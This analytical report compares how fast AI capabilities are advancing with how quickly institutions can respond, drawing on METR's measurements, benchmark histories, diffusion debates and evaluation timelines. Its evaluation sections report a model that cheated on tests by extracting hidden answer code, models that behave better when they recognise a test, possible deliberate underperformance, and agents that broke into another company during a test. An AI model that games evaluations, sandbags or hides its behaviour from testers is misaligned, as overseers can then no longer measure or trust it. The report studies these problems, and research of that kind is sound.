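thezvi reproduces METR's list of what it could examine. It includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also held about fifteen interviews with staff. Anthropic withheld a small number of items that it considered too sensitive. The small news site Bot Mutiny, in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), puts METR's effort at the equivalent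 of two and a half full-time people and says that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores rose about as much in one year as in the previous two.

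That interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times also reflects its other evidence. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report some disagreement within METR's team over this range.

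METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. If the pace has doubled, then on a simple reading AI use has added 80% of the old pace and everything else has added 20%. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said the help still comes mainly from AI working as an assistant, and little comes from AI doing research on its own.

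Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. In a separate METR survey, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, which METR also doubted.

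Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate productivity from code output instead of self-reports. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line is as useful and as concise as before, Kwa finds that all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him, and the assumption about code quality is a strong one, because AI systems can easily produce long code. Even if he is right, a company whose researchers are twice as productive would not necessarily improve its models twice as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and share a limited supply of computing power.

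Whether the pace will rise further depends partly on such limits. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

The study's largest weakness is that Anthropic redacted parts of the roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors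 would probably welcome hearing that its research had doubled in speed. However, the company could only remove evidence, and METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions. Publishing the full report might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What a plot against compute would miss

Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which is the most important result for comparing capability with institutions' response time.

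Suppose a developer's index score rises by 14 points a year while its training compute grows 3.5-fold, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. The score then rises by 26 points per order of magnitude of compute. If the score starts to rise 1.9 times as fast while compute grows at the same rate, the developer gains 27 points a year, or 49 points per order of magnitude. On a plot of score against training compute, the new models would appear above the old trend line. The plot would show that the developer was getting more capability out of each operation, but not that it was making nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

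A plot of the index against effective compute doesn't show this acceleration, because the new models lie further along the same curve. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a 1.9-fold increase in its pace means that effective compute has gone from growing tenfold a year to growing about 80-fold. An emergence curve that climbs from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in effective compute would keep its shape, but the climb would take a little over six months instead of twelve.

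An agency that tracked only chip purchases or the size of training runs would therefore have had no warning of the change. It would have multiplied the old slope by the usual growth in compute and predicted the old pace. To notice the acceleration, it would have needed dated capability scores, including scores for models the company had not yet released.

### Two benchmark lifetimes

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, show how quickly performance can change. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported these scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

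The two scores come from different problem sets. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. A model can lose marks for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may explain some of the increase, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been faulty and the best model of 2025 had solved all of them but been marked wrong, its true score would have been below 50%. A logistic curve fitted through the two published scores rises from 10% to 90% in about nine months.

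ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published it in March 2026, when the best score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. If we treat the score as a success rate, the three results lie close to a logistic curve that rises from 10% to 90% in about four months. Three results from different developers can't establish a trend, but scores clearly rose within months.

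On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory. That harness used features designed by OpenAI, while the 62.7% came from the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare developers. The 37-point difference between the two scores is larger than the 33-point gain between July and September. To say when models became able to do this kind of task, one has to decide whether to count the help that a developer's own software gives.

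These two tests probably overstate the general speed of progress. Benchmark designers look for problems that current models fail, developers work hard on tests that attract attention, and tests that models beat quickly are more newsworthy than tests on which scores hardly change. The examples are still relevant to an institution planning its response, because a capability of concern could improve at a similar pace, and nobody knew when these tests were published how long models would take to beat them.

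### Evidence against a general acceleration

Public models provide less support for a recent acceleration than METR's data from Anthropic does. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models on AECI. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model arrived about five months early. But Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only about one point above the old trend. These results fit a single jump followed by a return to the earlier pace, although Opus 4.7 is limited evidence either way because it was weaker than Mythos Preview and so did not advance the frontier.

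A single jump in capability affects institutions differently from a faster trend. A five-month jump brings every later capability forward by five months, so a response already under way has five months less, but the time between later capability levels stays the same. If the trend becomes twice as steep, that time is halved, so institutions also have less time for each new response.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four explanations of the Mythos result. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so the result could be a catch-up, or it could be a statistical accident, since one model barely changes a trend. Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring progress forward without making it faster afterwards. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests the model is about five times as large. Training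 may also have taught the model general skills for working on long tasks, in which case the faster progress should continue. Todd doubts a further explanation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast.

METR's later findings count against the compute explanation for the period as a whole, though a single large model could still have benefited from extra compute. They also make a one-time jump less likely, because the newer internal models kept the faster pace. The possibility that Anthropic was catching up is harder to dismiss, since it would explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, and why the ECI, which tracks the best model from any company, shows no comparable acceleration in 2026. The evidence for a second acceleration across the industry is still weak.

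Even a real acceleration may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration and the doubling time returns to seven months. After two years at 3.5 months per doubling, models' time horizons would still be about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, which equals two extra years of progress at the old rate. Later transitions would take as long as they used to, but institutions would have two fewer years to prepare for them.

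A different objection is that the measures cover the wrong work, since AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. A study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, examined code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. The changes had passed the automated tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. That result concerns the level of ability, not its growth. Usefulness could still grow as fast as the test score if the rejection rate stayed constant, but it would grow more slowly if developers improved only what the automated tests can detect.

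In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, Naam argues that the performance of OpenAI's models on the company's real research tasks had stayed roughly flat. His later analysis found growth far below what METR's trend would predict. Over five months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months should grow 2.6-fold, and one that doubles every seven months should grow 1.6-fold. Flat results are plainly inconsistent with the faster trend, unless the company's staff began giving the models harder work as the models improved. They are less clearly inconsistent with the slower trend, because noise could hide a 1.6-fold gain over a few months.

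Naam and METR could both be right, because METR's doubling covers well-specified tasks at Anthropic and Naam's figures cover actual research at OpenAI. The fast estimates probably overstate how quickly AI is becoming able to run a research project from beginning to end. METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant is consistent with this difference between well-specified tasks and actual research.

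### How late the public finds out

The Indian Express describes three of the unreleased models behind METR's estimate, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026 respectively. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

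According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their forecasts may have been reasonable given the evidence they had. METR dates the faster trend from October 2025 and published its measurement thirteen months later. By then, Anthropic had made progress that would have taken about two years at the old rate.

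Anthropic's public statements did not entirely make up for this. In August the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version it showed to METR. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true value was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The numerical difference is tiny, but "not yet" suggests that a threshold is still some way off.

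The wording mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public learned of that assessment on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned, which is about how long time horizons take to double at the latest estimated pace.

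## Whether capability or its spread through society sets the pace

A model that scores 90% on a test cannot affect employment until a company builds a product around it, other firms buy the product, and their staff change how they work. Economists call this spread of a technology into use diffusion, and for earlier technologies it often took decades. If AI affects society only as it diffuses, a legislature that needs three years to respond may have plenty of time, even when a capability goes from weak to strong in ten months.

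### The argument from slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, made this case in an April 2025 essay called "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity, the car and the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. Prospect magazine summarises their view as being that AI will take decades, not months, to transform most fields.

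Narayanan's slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology* divide the development and spread of AI into four stages. Researchers first invent a method with new capabilities, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into applications, such as a code editor with AI built in. In early adoption, individuals try them, for example by making simple apps for themselves. In the last stage, adaptation, organisations and laws change to suit the technology.

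A different factor limits the speed of each stage. Invention depends partly on feedback from use, because developers cannot learn everything they need in a laboratory. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, each round of AI progress therefore has to wait for wide deployment of the previous one. The analysis also mentions a possible exception. A system that became superhuman at coding might acquire general skills that let it advance in other fields with little feedback.

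Applications take time because developers must turn a capable model into a reliable product. AI tools that predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have often failed when hospitals used them. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations occur on the road.

Early adoption depends on how quickly people learn and change their habits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

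Adaptation is often the slowest stage because many people have to agree to it. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone. In the classic historical case, factory owners gained little for decades from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came only when they redesigned the whole factory.

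A better model removes few of these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that their forecast does not depend on AI progress slowing down, and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. METR's doubling times, however short, are not evidence against it either. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to risks: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed."

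### What the authors have revised

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they were wrong to attribute the feeling that AI is arriving faster than past technologies to a cognitive bias. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet had to wait until they could afford a computer, whereas a developer can now give hundreds of millions of people a new AI capability at once. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because access is just one step. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

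The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI really is normal. He accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs but not their relative calm about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor, the leading proponents of the diffusion argument, replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They said that they rely on slow diffusion only in their argument about labour, and that their separate argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability and how well society can withstand attacks. An attacker, they noted, can skip "the slow process of organizational adoption".

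### How fast firms are adopting AI

Surveys of firms mostly support the slow view. The share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026 on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). A logistic curve through those two figures takes about twelve years to rise from 10% to 90%. Rounding alone makes that estimate uncertain by several years, and a firm that uses AI for one small task counts the same as one that has reorganised around it. Still, twelve years is about sixteen times as long as the nine-month rise in scores on FrontierMath Tier 4.

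In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. This suggests that a year of wider use did not affect earnings at many more firms, though the effect may have grown among the 37%.

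Software is a harder test for the slow view, because AI is unusually good at coding and programmers adopted it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). If the two figures describe the same developers, each release now takes about twice as much coding activity. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in other fields, where earlier technology has already sped up much of the work AI can do, and the remaining bottlenecks often come from regulation.

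### Timing the growth of world output

The pace of change can also be measured by economic output. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anybody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, somebody will build a slightly worse version. He expected even that version to transform the world, so growth would rise before the most powerful systems exist. His test for a slow takeoff, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, compared with a normal rate of about 3%, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very fast for a government.

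AI can also improve gradually and fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose that everything else produces a constant 1 unit a year, and that AI output starts out tiny and multiplies by $m$ every year. Once AI output reaches $a$, total output doubles within the next year if

$$\frac{1+ma}{1+a} \ge 2, \quad \text{which means} \quad a \ge \frac{1}{m-2}.$$

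If AI output triples every year, this happens when $a$ reaches 1. Total output has by then nearly doubled over the previous four years, and a little growth in the rest of the economy completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold a year, it happens when $a$ is only one eighth. The economy has by then grown about 12% over the previous four years, and it doubles in the next year. AI output rises smoothly in both cases. A reader replying to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* defended Christiano's definition but also put the line between slow and fast takeoff at roughly threefold growth a year.

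Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, objected that economic output can lag behind the decisive events. He wants to know when people will lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, which he calls the point of no return. AI capabilities would lead to both faster growth and a point of no return, but after different delays. To speed up the world economy, firms have to design and test new products and then build factories. Taking political or military power may be faster, and it doesn't require cheap AI. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run cannot replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might find it worth the money. Kokotajlo accepted that growth could also come before the point of no return.

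Kokotajlo's historical example is weaker. He argued that by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. A commenter replied that the leading countries were already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. His main argument does not depend on the example, since it requires only that the two delays differ. A finance ministry can reasonably watch output for signs of economic disruption, but steady output would not reassure someone worried about an attack or a seizure of power.

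### Whether one project breaks away

In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), Matthew Barnett argued that calendar time matters less than whether a single project breaks away from the trend and builds an AI far more capable than any before it. His example of fast but continuous progress is the generative adversarial network (GAN), an early kind of image generator. In 2014 GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the pictures were nearly photorealistic. No project leapt far ahead during those four years; each paper made small improvements to the last one and used more computing power.

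Barnett cares about this because it affects which safety methods can work. Like Kulveit, he thinks gradual progress lets people deal with faulty systems as they appear, with help from other AI systems that are nearly as strong. He expects a failure in that case to look like a bad product launch. If one system instead leaps far ahead, its developers have to get its values right the first time.

That is a good reason to watch the gap between the leading project and the rest, but, as with Kulveit's argument, gradual progress helps only those who can act in time. In the GAN example, researchers could follow every step, but someone who wanted to forge a face went from no useful tool to a very good one in four years. That was long enough for a website to change its checks on user photographs, but perhaps not for a country to pass a new law.

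### Which harms have to wait for diffusion

Large-scale job losses need wide adoption, so the diffusion argument works well for them. Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that by May 2026 US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Suppose a labour ministry needs 18 months to set up a retraining scheme. Its speed ratio is 1.8 when measured against a ten-month climb in capability, which looks far too slow, but only about 0.13 when measured against a twelve-year climb in adoption. Some occupations can change faster than the average, though. A freelance translator's clients can switch to AI without reorganising anything, so the ministry would have much less time to help translators than office staff.

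In regulated professions, slow institutions can delay the adoption of AI, which gives them more time to respond to it. Doctors are unlikely to hand their decisions to a chatbot while malpractice liability, professional codes and the rules for medical devices discourage it. If regulators take years to change those rules, doctors will also take years to adopt the technology in this way.

Other harms need many users but no change in how organisations work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* mentions AI companions and "AI psychosis", mental-health trouble linked to flattering chatbots, as effects that surprised most observers. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the slower second stage to show that early growth did not last, but even a rare harm can affect many people among 100 million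 users, so institutions have months rather than decades to respond to such harms. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against harms that today's AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

A cyberattacker needs only access to a capable model. Some will have it on the day a developer releases one. Others may wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts that delay at a few months at most. If a capability takes ten months to develop and an agency needs 18 months to respond, a three-month delay still leaves the agency five months late.

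Slow diffusion can make this problem worse because defenders have to adopt the technology too. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences. A school has to find money and staff before it can use AI to look for flaws in its systems, while an attacker can start immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that societies have adapted to such tools before. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and they came to be used mainly for defence even though anyone could download them. But they also recall a period when attackers had such an advantage on the internet that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and attackers did a good deal of damage before defenders caught up.

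Biological attacks fall in between. An attacker who gets good advice from a model still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can intervene at those steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products. These requirements delay an attack, but surveys of business adoption don't measure that delay because it depends on what one person or small group can manage.

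Some harms can begin inside a single developer, before AI spreads through society. METR estimated that using AI had sped up Anthropic's research before the public could use the newest models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test that involved no customers. The claim that risks arise only when AI is deployed is wrong in such cases, unless "deployment" includes a developer's own tests and research.

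Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement inside a laboratory could lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes one from August 2026 arguing that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Kirgis and colleagues had tested this in two case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. This is evidence against fully automated research in the near term, but weaker evidence against a faster pace, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI that mainly assists human researchers.

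The right speed ratio therefore depends on the harm. It is the response time of whoever can prevent the harm, divided by the time taken by whatever must happen before the harm can occur.

| Harm | Whose response time to use | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses across the economy | Legislatures and labour ministries | Adoption by firms, probably years or decades |
| Harm to chatbot users | Developers and consumer regulators | Release and uptake by the public, often months |
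| Biological attack | Governments and suppliers of materials | The climb in capability, plus the attacker's practical work |
| Cyberattack | Developers and the owners of vulnerable systems | The climb in capability, plus up to a few months for access |
| Accident or loss of control inside a developer | The developer, or an overseer with inside access | The climb in capability, starting before release |

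A government can have time to spare in the first row of the table and still be late in the last two. It could sensibly use the Census figures to schedule a retraining programme, but not to judge how soon its hospitals need better protection against AI-assisted attacks.

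## How long it takes to evaluate a new capability

A hospital cannot prepare for a new kind of AI-assisted attack until someone finds out that models can carry it out. Running the test can be quick. When METR measures a model's time horizon, it starts about a thousand runs, which in theory take about a day, according to its tracker. The whole process takes METR at least one to two weeks, most of it spent on work before and after the runs.

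Before the main runs, METR's staff set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an open-weight model, they also have to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps none of the data, because some of METR's tasks are private. They then try the model on a small practice set, choose the software that gives it tools, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. The main runs often need restarting because the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. Afterwards, AI models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated. Several people check the flagged runs and decide their scores before METR calculates a result.

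Evaluation results can come out weeks or months after a model is announced or released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and METR added it to the tracker on 8 May. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR didn't publish the model's time horizon until February 2026. Early access can save more time than faster testing. METR had tested GPT-5 before its launch in August 2025, so it could publish the result at once.

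### Building tasks and timing people

The figure of one to two weeks also applies only if suitable tasks already exist. METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025 and released an improved set of tasks ten months later, in January 2026. The new set has 228 tasks, up from 170. Even this modest expansion relied on an existing collection, from which METR took 73 tasks that had passed its quality checks. METR also removed 15 tasks and updated 53 others, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or models could easily cheat.

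Long tasks are the slowest to prepare because people have to do them first. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. Contractors can work on different tasks in parallel, but timing a one-month task still takes at least a month. If METR wants three successful attempts at a 40-hour task, it has to pay for at least 120 hours of skilled work to time that one task.

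This burden grows as models improve. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow from 16 working hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, in roughly 13 months. Timing people on tasks that long would take at least a month, a quarter of the doubling time.

Models caught up with METR's new tasks almost immediately. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the set as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The warning came 14 weeks after the set's release, slightly longer than the 89-day doubling time METR had estimated using those tasks.

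Kinniment and colleagues published the replacement on 20 November, in an update whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". It adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. For the six and a half months between the warning and the update, METR's public chart could not reliably show how far the strongest models had advanced. At four months per doubling, that period covers about 1.6 doublings.

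Open-ended tasks add a new delay because a computer cannot simply check the answers. In one such task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. One task is weak evidence, and METR already uses AI to look for cheating. But if AI speeds up research on new models without speeding up the design of tests, evaluators will fall further behind.

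### Checking for cheating

METR considers it cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

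| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. None of the three rules solves the problem. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look weaker than it is, because it might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

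METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own results, and the long-term trend cannot show whether a new model has departed from it.

OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post under a nondisclosure agreement. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to the review, but that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. Such an agreement can therefore prevent an outside evaluator from publishing a warning based on that information, even if it finishes its work on time.

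Evaluation is also difficult because models often recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result. METR has started to study whether models could also deliberately do worse on tests of ability. If they can, evaluators will need to check for this as well as for undeserved success, and both checks require people to read records of what the model did.

Developers' release schedules leave little time for such work. Before the September 2026 release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary. It mainly wanted to know whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, a question it was also studying in its eleven-week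 investigation inside the company. A standard time-horizon evaluation takes at least about ten business days, even if nothing goes wrong.

### The biology trial

A benchmark can measure what a model does by itself, but finding out whether the model helps a person do something dangerous requires a study of people. The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory took almost eight months from its first session to publication.

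Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI group used models without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

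Access to AI made no clear difference to the main result, which was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

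These results are evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but they do not rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At the internet group's success rate, raising that chance to 80% would have required more than 600 participants, about four times as many as the trial had. A firmer answer would have required a much larger laboratory or several more rounds of the trial, and the models would have kept changing in the meantime.

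The paper is dated 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. In those six months, developers released at least eight more models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. On METR's software tasks, the 50% time horizon is about two hours for o3 and twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which is more than two and a half doublings.

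A better model may do little for someone who struggles with laboratory equipment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can demonstrate a technique. But the models' mistakes were also an obstacle. AI users did relatively well at growing cells, which requires careful handling, and struggled with a task in which the models had to analyse genetic sequences and often got them wrong. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and Hong and colleagues say that specialised biology systems released since the trial have already reduced them. They warn that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

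A method can also stop working before researchers repeat a study. METR ran a randomized trial and found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down. In the follow-up, some developers declined to take part, or left out tasks, because they expected AI to make the work faster. That removed some of the cases where AI helped most, so the results probably understated its effect. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task a poor measure of productivity. METR now regards this design as unreliable and is looking for alternatives.

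### Reviewing a developer's own assessment

Evaluators sometimes review evidence that a developer has already collected. This saves the time needed to build a test, but the review still takes time. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's review appeared on 8 May, ten to fourteen weeks later.

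METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the fact that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

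METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. By May, however, METR had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. Waiting had produced better evidence because the model's months in public use served as an additional test.

The drawback was that the conclusion applied to an older model. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month before the review appeared, and users' experience with Opus 4.6 could not show that a stronger model was safe. Relying on users' experience would also be a poor way to assess a model whose first serious failure might be a disaster.

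### Scheduling evaluations

Developers have to decide how often to test a model as they train and improve it. If they test too rarely, a capability can become dangerous between two evaluations. Early company rules therefore set the interval between tests in effective compute, which is supposed to track changes in ability better than elapsed time does.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from further training and better tools. A 2024 revision kept the fourfold step but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. In May 2024, the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which adapts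 a model after its main training run.

Both companies have since moved away from those figures. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind committed to testing regularly, without a fixed multiple of compute, and to setting alert levels low enough to give warning before the next round of tests. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026 and relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic said it would publish every three to six months. Anthropic also assesses individual models at release, as it did for Opus 5.5.

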